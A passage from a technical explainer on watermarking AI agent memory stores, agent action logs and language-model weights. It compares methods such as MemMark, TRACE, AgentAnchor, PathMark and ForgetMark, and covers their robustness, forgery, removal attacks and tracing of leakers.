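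To detect the mark, the verifier recomputes $r$ for the recorded action and gives the action a score of $-\ln(1-r)$, which is 1.61 for B. Scores average 1 in an unmarked log and at least $1 + H/2$ in a marked one, where $H$ is the entropy in natural-log units. The score doesn't use the odds, so the verifier doesn't need to have saved them.

The other mark, the tally channel, controls how many records follow each decision. The key, the task's identifier and the decision's position determine whether there should be one record or two. If there should be two, TRACE adds a record that repeats information already in the log. Rewriting the text doesn't change the count. An unmarked log has an even chance of matching the pattern at each decision, so the chance that it matches at all of 30 decisions is about one in a billion.

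### How the two channels performed

Gao and colleagues deleted random observations (the results that tools return) from ToolBench logs. In a separate attack, a language model replaced each recorded action with another plausible one. The table gives detection scores in standard deviations above the average for unmarked logs, and the detection threshold is 2. Each score pools about 120 tasks.

| Attack | TRACE, selection | TRACE, tally | AgentMark | Red-green |
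|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.34 | 14.34 | 15.85 | 7.09 |
| 70% of observations deleted | 4.06 | below 2 | 8.67 | 2.80 |
| Every action replaced | −3.51 | 14.34 | −4.04 | 0.29 |

AgentMark withstood deletion better than TRACE's selection channel because it uses a random linear code, but replacing the actions erased its mark. Replacement also drove TRACE's selection score below zero, because every substituted action had lost the original keyed contest and losing actions tend to have low numbers. Pooling more logs would only lower the score further.

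The agent's success rate barely changed. With TRACE it completed 83.6% of the standard ALFWorld tasks, compared with 82.4% without a watermark, and 76.6% of the ToolBench tasks, compared with 77.2%. The tally channel added 11 or 12 redundant records to the logs for each ALFWorld task.

Combining the attacks was more effective. Gao and colleagues report that the stronger channel stayed above 2 except when the attacker deleted 70% of observations and replaced at least 60% of actions, and in one marginal case with 50% deleted and 80% replaced. Under a stricter threshold that allows 1% false positives, detection is weak for more combinations of deletion and replacement. With half the observations deleted and at least 60% of actions replaced, the tally channel detected the mark in 22% to 67% of runs, and the selection channel never detected it.

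A reseller could also delete only the redundant records, which are easy to recognise because each repeats earlier information and has no decision of its own. This would leave one record after each decision and reduce the tally to chance. Gao and colleagues answer that the developer, who runs the live service, can compare the reseller's log with its own record of what the agent did. They assume that this audit is available and didn't test it.

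### Could a memory store carry two marks?

A memory store could provide two channels, with wording in the role of TRACE's selection channel. For Dave's note, the context could be his original message, which A-MEM stores in the note, and the keyed contest would choose among the four descriptions. The owner could later score the stored description using only the note and the key, with no sidecar. Deleting other notes would not affect the score, because each note would contain its own context.

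Nobody has tested this, but the bound from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of its strength. MemMark's wording decisions averaged 1.26 bits of entropy, or 0.87 in natural-log units, so each would add at least 0.44 to the expected score. Over the 465 wording decisions in the A-MEM test, the total would average at least 9 standard deviations above chance. If A-MEM later rewrote half of those descriptions without a mark, that would fall to about 4.7. The owner could still detect the agent's mark this way, but the method doesn't currently carry a 40-bit customer identifier.

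Links could carry a mark that survives rewriting, since rewording two notes doesn't change whether a link joins them. The context would have to come from something other than the text, such as when the agent created each note. Creation times have an advantage over positions because deleting one note doesn't change the times of the others. With 143 link decisions averaging 1.14 bits, the same bound gives an expected score of about 4.7 standard deviations. MemMark already uses links to carry its mark, but it loses this resistance to rewriting because it depends on the exact prompt.

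A thief could attack the link channel by shifting the timestamps slightly or by choosing new links. New links might not hurt retrieval much. When Zhang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random, A-MEM still found 50% of the relevant records, compared with 60% normally. TRACE also gets protection from its audit, because a reseller's log has to match a service the developer is still running. The owner of a stolen memory lacks that protection, since the thief's copy doesn't have to match anything the owner can see.

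Rebuilding would remove both marks, because a new model would produce new wording and links. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for TRACE, which leaves no mark if the reseller runs the task on a different model. They also cite a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhang and others that an attacker can erase any strong watermark if they can make small changes and check that the result is still good. If the proof applies to memory, a thief could meet both conditions by using a model to reword the notes and a set of test questions to check the result.

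## What does a match prove, and can it be forged?

If the thief leaves the sidecars in place and the owner's key matches the choices in a copy found on somebody else's computer, the owner has good evidence that the key shaped those memory writes. Most other claims the owner might want to make need separate evidence.

| Claim | Does it follow from a match? | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
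| This key shaped these writes | Yes, if the match is well beyond chance and nobody built the records to fit the key | Results for random keys, and proof of the records' date |
| The owner's agent wrote them | Only if nobody else could use the key | Evidence of who held the key |
| Somebody stole this copy | No | Access logs, a contract or signs of a break-in |
| A particular person leaked it | No | A different mark in each person's copy |
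| The contents are true | No | Independent evidence of the facts |

Zhang and colleagues warn that a memory can pass verification without being true or safe. In Louck's example of a malicious web page, the agent would watermark its summary of the page like any other note. A match could then count against the owner by tying the harmful note to the owner's agent.

### Lawful copies

People now routinely move memories between assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt for their old assistant that requests every stored memory about them, word for word where possible. They paste the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as new entries. Claude will also write out its own memories verbatim for use elsewhere.

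Gemini has a similar tool. It reached the Arab world in March 2026, according to Google's *Make the switch* (2026), and Google was still promoting it in November (*ICYMI*, 2026). Gemini also accepts full chat histories, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download them from ChatGPT and Claude. That help page lists the UK as excluded, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces the import tools there. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the same copy-and-paste method for ChatGPT's saved memories.

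If one of these assistants used MemMark, a text export would leave out the sidecars, and the owner couldn't read the mark. But somebody who moves an OpenClaw folder or a Graphiti database to a new computer takes everything in it, including the sidecars. A lawful copy would therefore match as well as a stolen one. Whether the person was entitled to make the copy depends on agreements that the mark doesn't record.

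When a new assistant imports memories from an old one, it writes entries containing facts it didn't gather. If the new assistant marks those entries, a match will identify it, even if the old assistant spent several years gathering the facts.

### Finding the leaker

MemMark embeds its mark when the agent writes a memory, so every later copy has the same mark, whether an employee, a contractor or malware made it.

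To trace a leaker, the owner would have to give each recipient a slightly different copy. MemMark's sidecars already list acceptable alternatives, so the owner could vary the wording of the notes in each copy, keep the sidecars private, and record who received which version. If one recipient leaked a copy unchanged, comparing it with the record would identify the leaker.

Recipients who compare their copies can see where the wording differs and mix the versions. Collusion-resistant fingerprinting codes are designed for this problem. They usually rely on the marking assumption, which *The Blob* (2020) defines to mean that where all the colluders' copies have the same symbol, the colluders can output only that symbol.

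Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed an early code of this kind. A small version for three recipients uses nine notes, each with two possible wordings, 0 and 1:

- Recipient 1: 111-111-111
- Recipient 2: 000-111-111
- Recipient 3: 000-000-111

If recipients 1 and 2 collude, their copies differ only in the first block, so they can't remove the 1s in the second. The owner finds the first block that is mostly 1s and accuses the recipient with that number, who will be one of the two.

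*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of a leaked copy with the code 001-011-111, for which this rule accuses recipient 2. But recipients 1 and 3 could have made that copy without recipient 2, since their versions differ in all of the first six notes. Blocks of three are too short to be safe, so a practical version uses long blocks. It also secretly shuffles the notes so that colluders can't tell which block each belongs to, and accuses somebody only when the share of 1s jumps clearly from one block to the next.

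Long blocks make for long codes. Boneh and Shaw's length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders $c$, which *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) calls impractical. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square of $c$ and proved that no code can do better by more than a constant factor. Later work lowered the constant. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, found that a fifth of the original length is typically enough. *The Blob* gives a sufficient length of about

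$$L \approx \frac{\pi^2}{2}\, c^2 \ln\frac{U}{P}$$

bits, where $U$ is the number of recipients and $P$ is the chance of a false accusation. With ten recipients, two colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation, this comes to 318 bits, eight times the length of MemMark's payload. Raising the number of recipients to 10,000 increases it only to 455 bits, but five colluders among the original ten would require nearly 2,000. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) reports that better decoders bring the constant down from about 4.9 to 2.

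The marking assumption is also too optimistic for agent memory, because a thief can reword any note, including those that are the same in every copy. If colluders can erase the mark from half of the positions where their copies match, the code must be four times as long. If malware steals the owner's own copy, there is no recipient to trace.

### Learning a mark by watching it

Someone might also forge a mark to blame an agent's owner for something the agent never did. Rahaman and colleagues consider a vendor who disputes a purchase made through a shopping agent. Companies that relay the agent's traffic can see its logs and could forge one that appears to come from the agent.

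A forger doesn't need the secret key if the key's effects repeat. Suppose a watermark derives its random numbers from the key and the agent's last three actions. Whenever those three actions recur, the watermark makes the same next actions more likely. A forger can count how often the agent takes each action after those three, compare the counts with the recorded odds to learn which actions the watermark makes more likely, and then swap those actions into an unmarked log.

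AgentAnchor, the method that Rahaman and colleagues propose, prevents this by deriving a new key at each step $t$ that also depends on the session:

$$k_t = \mathrm{HMAC}_\kappa(D \,\|\, \mathrm{sid} \,\|\, \nu \,\|\, \Psi_t)$$

HMAC is a standard pseudorandom function, $\kappa$ is the owner's secret, and $D$ is a fixed label. $\Psi_t$ records which of four broad categories of meaning each of the agent's last three observations falls into, and $\nu$ is the version of the public list of categories. The public session identifier, $\mathrm{sid}$, must be new for every session. The step key splits the possible actions into two groups. Unlike MemMark, AgentAnchor changes the agent's odds, raising those of one group to encode a bit derived from the owner's 8-bit identifier.

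To test the session identifier, Rahaman and colleagues marked ALFWorld logs using four different inputs to the step key. For each input, a simulated forger studied 200 marked logs and then edited 50 unmarked ones.

| Input to the step key, besides the secret | Genuine logs detected, out of 50 | Forgeries detected, out of 50 | Forgeries attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number and last three actions | 48 | 17 | 8 |
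| Last three actions | 47 | 9 | 4 |
| Categories of recent observations | 45 | 41 | 21 |
| The same categories and a fresh session identifier | 44 | 1 | 0 |

Keys based on categories alone were easiest to forge, probably because three observations in four categories give only 64 combinations, which recur often. The action-based keys are modeled on those of AgentMark and SeqWM, but the test used AgentAnchor's own embedding and verification, so it didn't measure forgery rates for those two systems. The forger was also unusually well informed, having seen marked versions of the same tasks and the unmarked agent's odds.

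The stronger of two simulated forgers changed 84% of the actions with or without the session identifier, but with the identifier, the preferences it had learned from old sessions were useless in a new one.

The proof behind this relies on random-key calibration, as in SeqWM. A new session identifier gives HMAC inputs that the forger has never seen in use, so a forgery matches the owner's key no better than it matches a random key. In these tests, the owner's key had to outscore 999 random keys, so a forgery would pass at most about one time in a thousand. At that rate, the 672 decisions about fresh-session forgeries would produce at most about 0.67 false detections on average, and they produced one. A forger with a thousand attempts could still expect about one success, so a verifier who faces repeated claims needs a stricter threshold.

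The protection failed when sessions repeated. After the forger studied 200 logs that included all 50 target sessions, 44 of 50 forgeries passed detection and the verifier attributed 25 to the owner. With the forged logs pooled in groups of five, the verifier attributed all 30 groups to the owner.

AgentAnchor's verifier names an owner only if the owner's key beats the random keys, the log has enough independent evidence to determine all eight bits, and one identifier scores higher than every other. Otherwise, it abstains. Weaker evidence can be enough to confirm a match with an identifier that somebody named in advance. On genuine ALFWorld logs, the verifier named the right owner in 42 of 50 cases and never named a wrong one. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it named the right owner in only 13 of 30 cases, again with no wrong owners, and many of the other logs had too little evidence.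 Pooling logs in groups of five gave the right answer for every group on both benchmarks.

Abstaining protects innocent people but lets some thieves go undetected. Removing the session identifier from a log made the verifier abstain every time. Editing the logs also led the verifier to give the wrong name in 8 of 2,970 decisions.

### Forging a MemMark record

Zhang and colleagues didn't test learned forgery. MemMark should resist the basic attack because dialogue identifiers and other details keep its contexts from repeating, so studying old choices should reveal nothing about new ones.

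But a forger can reuse an old context. Rahaman and colleagues assume that a trusted party, such as the marketplace that starts each session, keeps a list of genuine session identifiers. A MemMark verifier with only a snapshot must take the contexts from the disputed file.

Suppose a forger has the genuine record for Dave's note, where the key and context lead to point 90 on a circle of 100. The stored description has a 7% probability and covers points 90 to 96. The forger keeps the context and probabilities but replaces the description with a false one saying that Dave photographs his neighbours through their windows. In the published formula, the shift depends on the context and not on the candidates' wording, so replay still lands on point 90, which the false description now covers, and reports a match.

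The signed anchor would expose this forgery because the altered record no longer matches the signed root. But the forgery would fool a verifier who accepts replay without a valid signature. This considerably weakens the case for keyed choices, which were supposed to help most when the signatures were gone.

Adding the candidates and odds to the input of the pseudorandom function should fix the problem:

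$$s = \mathrm{PRF}\big(K,\ \mathrm{ctx} \,\|\, H(C) \,\|\, H(\pi)\big) \bmod N$$

Changing one word would then give an unrelated shift, and the proof that the odds survive would still hold.

A forger could also give a false sentence a probability of 99%, so that almost any key would select it. Random-key calibration would detect this, because the owner's key would no longer stand out from random keys.

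Even if nobody forges a watermark, a match covers only the records that pass the check. Somebody could mix invented records with genuine ones and present the whole file as the agent's memory. A verifier should therefore report which records matched instead of giving one verdict on the file.

### Who can hold the key

Checking MemMark's mark requires replaying its choices with the same secret key used to make them, so anyone who can check the mark can also create it. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this is also true of AgentAnchor, and they assume that everyone who holds the key is honest.

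If the owner keeps the key private in a dispute, the other side has to trust the owner's own test. If the owner gives the key to an outside expert, the expert can fabricate evidence for any payload, and so can anyone who steals the key.

The owner could limit the risk of forgery by deriving a separate key for each session from a master key and disclosing only the keys for the disputed sessions. The expert could then forge records for those sessions but not for others. To rule out those forgeries too, the owner could give a third party a hash of the disputed snapshot before disclosing anything.

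The codes that trace leakers have similar problems. A provider who knows every recipient's code can put any one of those codes in a copy and accuse that recipient of leaking it. Asymmetric fingerprinting tries to prevent this by hiding part of each recipient's code from the provider. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* explains that earlier asymmetric methods don't work with Tardos codes, which depend on a secret known only to the provider. It also describes a way to frame someone without making a forged copy, and proposes a new protocol.

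Storing the watermark key safely is harder, because the agent needs it at every write. If the key is in the agent's folder, a thief can take it along with the memory, as happened with the private key in the OpenClaw theft. A separate machine could hold the key and return only the shift for each decision. An intruder on the agent's computer could still request shifts and make marked records, but only until someone cut off the intruder's access.

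Once a key leaks, a match no longer shows who wrote a record. Older records can remain useful if the owner can prove they existed before the leak.

### Rival owners

A thief can claim a memory without the owner's key by deleting the original sidecars, choosing a new key and writing new sidecars to fit that key.

For Dave's note, suppose the thief's key, payload and invented context lead to point 60. The thief lists four descriptions at 25% each and puts the real one third, where it covers points 50 to 74, so the replay selects it. After doing this for enough notes, the thief signs the records with a new signing key. The snapshot then yields all 40 bits of the thief's identifier, even though the thief hasn't changed any of the memories.

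Zhang and colleagues' wrong-key test doesn't cover this attack, because it tries incorrect keys on records made with the right one. Random-key calibration wouldn't catch it either, because the thief built the records to fit the thief's own key, which therefore matches them better than random keys do.

The owner needs evidence of when the records existed. At the end of each session, the owner could send the root of that session's Merkle tree to a timestamping service, which signs the root with the current time. The root is a hash, so the service learns nothing about the user's conversations. The owner could later produce a record and its inclusion path to show that the record existed by that date. The thief could timestamp the new sidecars too, but only with a later date.

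Backdating would be harder with a public log than with a single service because outsiders could keep copies of the log, as they do with the certificate logs that Laurie and colleagues describe. Either approach works only if the owner starts before the theft and still has the records behind the hashes. The date also doesn't prove authorship, since a thief could timestamp the stolen records before the owner does.

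Marks that anyone can check would address the need to trust whoever holds the key. With a verifiable random function, the owner uses a private key to compute a random-looking number and a proof that it is correct. Anyone can check the proof with the matching public key, but producing new numbers requires the private key. MemMark could use these numbers as its shifts and store the proofs in the sidecars, so an outside expert could repeat the check without being able to forge a mark. The thief could still delete the proofs, or build new sidecars with a different private key and publish the matching public key.

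## How does marking memory relate to marking model weights?

The choice between marking an agent's memory and marking its language model's weights depends on what a thief is likely to take. A mark in memory can identify copied notes whichever model reads them, but it can't identify a copied model. That requires a mark in the weights, which works whatever notes the model uses but doesn't appear in the notes themselves. Marking weights is the older technique, and the marks are usually harder to remove, but many agent owners can't use it because they rent their model from another company.

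### Bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in an image classifier. They took one layer, averaged its filters so that the filters' order would not matter, and wrote the result as a list of numbers $w$. The owner's key is a matrix $X$ of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies each number in $w$ by the matching number in row $j$ and adds up the products:

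$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $w$ is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the row is (1, 2, −1). The sum is −0.4, so the bit is 0. To store a 1, the owner has to change the weights, for example to (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), which gives a sum of 0.1.

Moving the weights of a finished model damages it. When Uchida and colleagues tried this, getting every bit right raised the classifier's error rate from 8.0% to 10.6%. They had more success embedding the mark during training, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

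$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

Here $E_0$ measures mistakes on the images, and $E_R$ grows when a bit is wrong or only barely right. The key $X$ stays fixed while training adjusts the weights to it. A large network has many settings that work about equally well, so training could find one that also encoded the message. The marked classifier's error rate was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one.

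The mark held 256 bits in 576 averaged numbers. All 256 were still correct after further training, even on a different set of images. They also remained correct when Uchida and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, but two were wrong at 80%. Writing a second 256-bit mark into the same layer flipped about 31% of the original bits. When both marks were in a later layer with four times as many numbers, only 0.4% flipped.

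The readout proves nothing unless the owner can show that $X$ existed before the dispute. Anyone with the weights can generate a random row of $X$ and flip its signs if it gives the wrong bit. Doing this 256 times produces a key that reads any chosen message from any model, without training. The remedy is a dated commitment to $X$, as it is for forged MemMark sidecars.

### Secret inputs with trained answers

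An owner may be unable to inspect a suspect model's weights if the model runs behind a website. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, designed a mark that the owner can check by sending inputs to the model. They chose 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and mixed two of the images into each batch of training data.

The marked classifier learned all 100 labels. An unmarked classifier matched seven, close to the ten expected from guessing among ten labels. On ordinary images, the marked classifier was right 93.8% of the time and the unmarked one 93.4%.

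The owner publishes a commitment to each image and label before releasing the model, then reveals the images and labels if there is a dispute. Anyone who sees them can then retrain the model to remove the watermark, so the simple version works only once for each set. Adi and colleagues also outline a protocol that proves ownership without revealing the images.

How well a mark lasts depends on when it is added. A classifier that learned the secret images from the start of training kept roughly the same accuracy on them through four kinds of fine-tuning (further training on new or existing data). When Adi and colleagues instead added the images to a finished classifier, much of the mark disappeared after they replaced the output layer and retrained all the weights.

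Checking this mark gives only a yes or no for one key, because the mark doesn't encode a message. To trace a leak, the owner would have to train a separate copy of the model for each customer, each with its own images. A more recent method, *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), gives each user a different key without retraining the model, but MemMark has no equivalent.

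### Fingerprints that add nothing

Fingerprinting, in the strict sense, identifies a model by features it already has, so the owner can use it even if the model was stolen before anyone marked it. Researchers also use the word for planted marks, and for codes that make each recipient's copy different.

In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare how two models react to small contradictions. They use 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, they record how the change affects attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on earlier ones. They summarize the change in each part of the model with three numbers, and the results for all 60 pairs form a table $F$ with 60 rows. The same GitHub account hosts the code for AttnDiff and MemMark.

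Two models of different sizes have tables of different widths, so AttnDiff doesn't compare the rows directly. It computes $K = FF^\top$, a 60-by-60 grid of how alike the model's reactions to any two prompt pairs are, subtracts the averages to get $\bar K$, and compares the grids:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(F, F') = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar K')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar K)\ \mathrm{tr}(\bar K' \bar K')}}$$

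The score is 1 if the two grids have the same pattern. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.986 against the original, while four models from other families scored below 0.22.

AttnDiff separated derived models from unrelated ones less cleanly in a larger test. The reported precision implies that, with a cutoff of 0.25, it recognised all 36 derived models but also flagged 8 of 33 unrelated ones. With a cutoff of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models, but the scores imply that it missed 8 of the 36 derived ones.

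A fingerprint also identifies a model's family rather than its owner. If two companies separately fine-tune Llama-2 for their agents, both models will closely match Llama-2, and so probably each other. A high similarity score therefore couldn't show that one company had copied the other. A planted mark could, because only one company's model would have it.

### Newer marks for language models

*PathMark* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) marks mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The owner picks two experts in each of the last six layers and trains the router to send every token through them whenever the input begins with a secret string such as "@@@@". In one test, the chosen experts received 95.5% of the routing probability after the secret string, compared with 6.4% in an unmarked model.

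The choice of experts encodes an identifier. A layer with 60 experts has 30 separate pairs, so six layers allow $30^6$, or 729 million, combinations, which is about 29.4 bits. The capacity is much lower in a model with fewer experts. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the four models tested, has eight per layer, so six layers would allow only 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits.

In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mark a model by making it forget answers instead of teaching it a secret one. They find 100 ordinary questions that the model answers confidently, then train it until those answers become very unlikely, with 900 general examples to protect its other abilities. The owner can then ask a suspect model the same questions and count how many of the original answers have a probability below one in a thousand. The mark lowered the average score on 18 benchmarks from 0.640 to 0.631.

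ForgetMark's questions look natural, so a thief can't easily filter them out. But an unrelated model may be unable to answer them. Choosing questions with confident answers reduces this risk, but LLaMA-3-8B assigned the chosen answers an average probability of only 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the unmarked Qwen model that supplied them. An owner would need to test the questions on many unrelated models before relying on missing answers as evidence.

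### What survives changes to the model

The table shows how these methods held up against four common changes. Merging combines the weights of two models, quantisation stores the weights with less precision, and distillation trains a new model on an old one's outputs. The methods use different measures, so the rows can't be ranked.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Merging | Quantisation to 4 bits | Distillation into a new model |
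|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMark | About 95% detection after 30 passes through the data | Not reported | 100% detection | Excluded |
| ForgetMark | 87% of questions after 1,000 steps, 23% after 20,000 | 2% or 100% of questions, depending on the method, when the marked model has a weight of only 10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| AttnDiff | Similarity of at least 0.986 for Llama-2 models | Similarity of at least 0.956 when merging weights | Similarity of 0.945 to 0.997 | No direct test |

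PathMark did much better than an older trained-answer mark, which fell from 90% to 40% in the same fine-tuning test. It also survived an attempt to overwrite it with ten passes of training that used an attacker's secret string and experts. Afterward, detection was 99% for the owner's mark but also 97% for the attacker's, so a dispute would again depend on dated records.

ForgetMark's decline is more worrying for an owner because the fine-tuning used ordinary chat data, so a thief just trying to adapt the model could remove most of the mark by accident.

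None of this work shows that a weight mark survives distillation into a new model. AttnDiff's distillation test compares each distilled model with the base model it started from, not with its teacher. For example, it compares the original Qwen2.5-14B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.987, so the test is closer to a fine-tuning test.

A more relevant AttnDiff result involves FuseLLM, which started from Llama-2 and learned from the output probabilities of two other models, including MPT-7B. FuseLLM's weights had no measurable similarity to MPT's, but AttnDiff gave the two models a score of 0.785, compared with 0.22 for Llama-2 and MPT. A fingerprint may therefore pick up some of what a model learns from another model's outputs, but this is only one example.

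A watermark in a model's weights does not survive distillation for the same reason that MemMark does not survive when a memory is rebuilt from its original messages. In both cases, the thief keeps what is useful but makes new choices about how to store it.

### Hiding a mark without removing it

A thief who runs the stolen model as an online service controls what the owner can see. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods that owners check by querying the model. The attacks defeated every check for eight methods, 94% of checks for another and 65% for the last, and the models remained almost as useful to ordinary users.

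The simplest attack works on marks that depend on an exact answer. A model trained to give a secret answer assigns it a very high probability, so the attacker blocks the few most likely tokens at the start of each reply. If the secret question were "What is the capital of France?" and the trained answer "Paris", the model might begin with "The" and never give the exact reply. A verifier can look for the answer anywhere in the text, but the attacker can then suppress similar words too. An attacker can also reject strange-looking questions or learn the statistical pattern that a mark leaves in the model's text.

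The mark is still in the weights after these attacks, and an owner who gets a court order to inspect the weights could find it. PathMark makes the same distinction. It offers a query check, in which the secret string alone produces a fixed reply, but treats the routing as the real proof. A service could probably defeat the query check by rejecting inputs like "@@@@" without affecting normal users.

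### Which theft each mark can trace

A weight mark would have been useless to the victim of the OpenClaw theft, because the malware took no model weights.

| What the thief takes | Mark in the memory | Mark in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, for use with a different model | Readable if the sidecars survive | Absent |
| Memory, for use with the same rented model | Readable if the sidecars survive | Shows only that both agents use that model |
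| Weights, for use with new memories | Absent | Readable |
| Memory and weights | Readable if the sidecars survive | Readable |

Most deployed agents use closed models that the agent's developer can't modify, according to An and colleagues. Huang and colleagues add that retraining a general-purpose model is expensive. The model's supplier could mark the weights, but all its customers would share that mark, so it would identify the supplier and not the owner of a particular agent.

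An owner may also replace the model every few months while the memory keeps growing. Each new model would need a new weight mark, but MemMark's existing records would stay valid. A weight mark has the advantage of being complete on the day of release, while a MemMark payload builds up over hundreds of write decisions.

The marks also differ in what a verifier has to obtain:

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the mark can encode |
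|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | The weights | 256 bits |
| Adi and colleagues | Answers to secret inputs | Yes or no for each key |
| PathMark | The weights, or replies for the simpler check | About 29 bits with 60 experts |
| ForgetMark | Replies, or the probabilities of particular answers | Yes or no for each key |
| AttnDiff | The weights of both models | Nothing, because it adds no mark |
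| MemMark | The memory store with its sidecars | 40 bits |

If a stolen agent is available only through a chat window, the owner can still test the model behind it with secret questions. MemMark can't be checked through chat because an agent's replies don't include the sidecars.

An owner who runs a private model could mark both the memory and the weights, using separate keys. Finding both marks in a suspect agent would be strong evidence that somebody had copied the whole agent. If each test had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand and the errors were independent, an uncopied agent would test positive on both about once in a million times. Finding only the memory mark would suggest that the thief had changed models. Finding only the weight mark would mean that the thief had left the memory behind or that the sidecars were gone.

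Two matches would not prove that the memory and the model came from the same theft, or that they had ever belonged to the same agent. To link the two, the owner could hash the model's weights together with the root of the memory's Merkle tree and have a timestamping service sign the result. The signature would show that one person had committed to both by that date.

### What removal costs the thief

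A thief who attacks a weight mark directly may damage the model without removing the mark. In PathMark's tests, an attacker who knew which layers held the mark removed their least-used experts. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 13.1 with a tenth of the experts removed to 23.8 with half removed. Detection was still 90% with half removed.

Removing a fingerprint doesn't always damage the model this much. ForgetMark faded under fine-tuning that a thief might want to do anyway. In another test, an attacker trained a model to suppress the reactions that AttnDiff measures, and the model became slightly better at predicting text. The score fell from 0.992 to 0.738 on the 12 prompt pairs the attacker knew, but it was still 0.991 on 60 new pairs. The fingerprint survived because the owner had kept some prompts secret.

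Removing MemMark is even easier, since the thief only has to delete the sidecars. Removing a weight mark by retraining the language model requires specialised hardware and suitable data, and the thief may not know whether it has worked. This difficulty is the main practical advantage of weight marks, though a thief who offers only a chat service can avoid retraining by filtering questions and replies.

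### Memory inside the model

Some agents keep memories in a form closer to weights than to notes. MemOS, a memory-management system for language models that researchers proposed in 2025, divides memory into three types:

- **Plaintext memory** is text and records outside the model, such as Dave's note in A-MEM. MemMark marks this type.
- **Activation memory** consists of numbers that the model computes while reading, mainly the key-value cache. Saving the cache for Dave's note lets the model use the note again without rereading it.
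- **Parameter memory** is knowledge in the weights. An owner could train a model on Dave's conversations until it answered "photography" without any note.

The usual way to give one user private weights is an adapter, a small add-on to an otherwise unchanged model. LoRA, a common type, adds the product of two thin matrices, $AB$, to a large weight matrix. Stealing an adapter file can therefore mean stealing both a memory and part of a model.

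Weight marks should work on adapters in principle. ForgetMark already stores its mark in a LoRA adapter, although that adapter contains no user's memories. Space is unlikely to be a problem either. The adapter in AttnDiff's suppression test had about 1.6 million trainable numbers, and Uchida and colleagues needed only 576 for 256 bits. But their readout would have to use the product $AB$ and not the separate matrices. For any invertible matrix $R$,

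$$(AR)(R^{-1}B) = AB,$$

so a thief could scramble both matrices without changing the model's behaviour.

A marked adapter would have an advantage over MemMark, because the thief couldn't delete the mark as a separate file, and deleting the adapter would also delete the memories. However, an adapter that learns from each new conversation is constantly being fine-tuned, which is how ForgetMark lost its mark. The owner would have to check the mark after each update and renew it when necessary.

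Saved activations are harder to classify as memory or weights. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), a paper with a confusingly similar name, reads a mark from the internal state of spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons build up a charge and fire when it passes a threshold. A secret input pushes chosen neurons above their thresholds for a 1 and keeps them below for a 0. The verifier accepts a model if at least 51 of 64 bits match, which would happen by chance about once in a million attempts. On a 215-million-parameter language model, all 20 genuine keys passed, even after 90% of the model was pruned or its output layers were replaced. None of 30,000 random keys passed.

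That mark is still a weight mark, because training puts it in the weights and it appears in the activations only when the model runs. It would not label a saved cache of Dave's conversations. None of the methods described here has been tested on such a cache or on an adapter that holds a user's memories.

A cache may need a mark less than a note does, since it normally works only with the model that produced it. To use the memories with another model, a thief would need them as text, either from the original notes or by asking the first model what it remembers. Asking a model with a marked adapter what it remembers would also extract the memories without the mark.

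## Could other marks or records trace the same theft?

An owner who kept a dated backup of an agent's memory can usually trace a copied file without a watermark. If the copy can only be queried through a chat service, a few invented facts planted in the memory are probably the best test. Most other watermarks for agents are designed to detect other kinds of theft, such as training a new model on an agent's actions, and would not detect a copied memory.

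The methods below are for an owner who either has only the suspect memory file or can only send questions to a suspect service and read its replies.

### Marks in the wording of the notes

A text watermark hides its signal in the words a language model picks. The red-green kind favours a green share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, much as the red-green agent watermark favours green actions. To check a text of $T$ tokens, the verifier counts the green ones, $g$, and computes

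$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

An unmarked text should score near 0, and a score above 4 would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

An owner could mark an agent's notes this way. MemMark's test on A-MEM produced 465 descriptions. If each has 25 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and marking raises the share of green tokens to 30%, then $z$ is about 12. The owner could detect this mark from the file alone, without sidecars. If a thief had an unmarked model reword half the descriptions, $z$ would still be about 6, but rewording them all would remove the mark.

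This is only an estimate, and there seems to be no published test on agent memory. The owner also needs control over the model's word probabilities, which rented models rarely allow. The owner could instead pass each description through a small local model that adds the mark, but the rewording would affect which questions retrieve the note.

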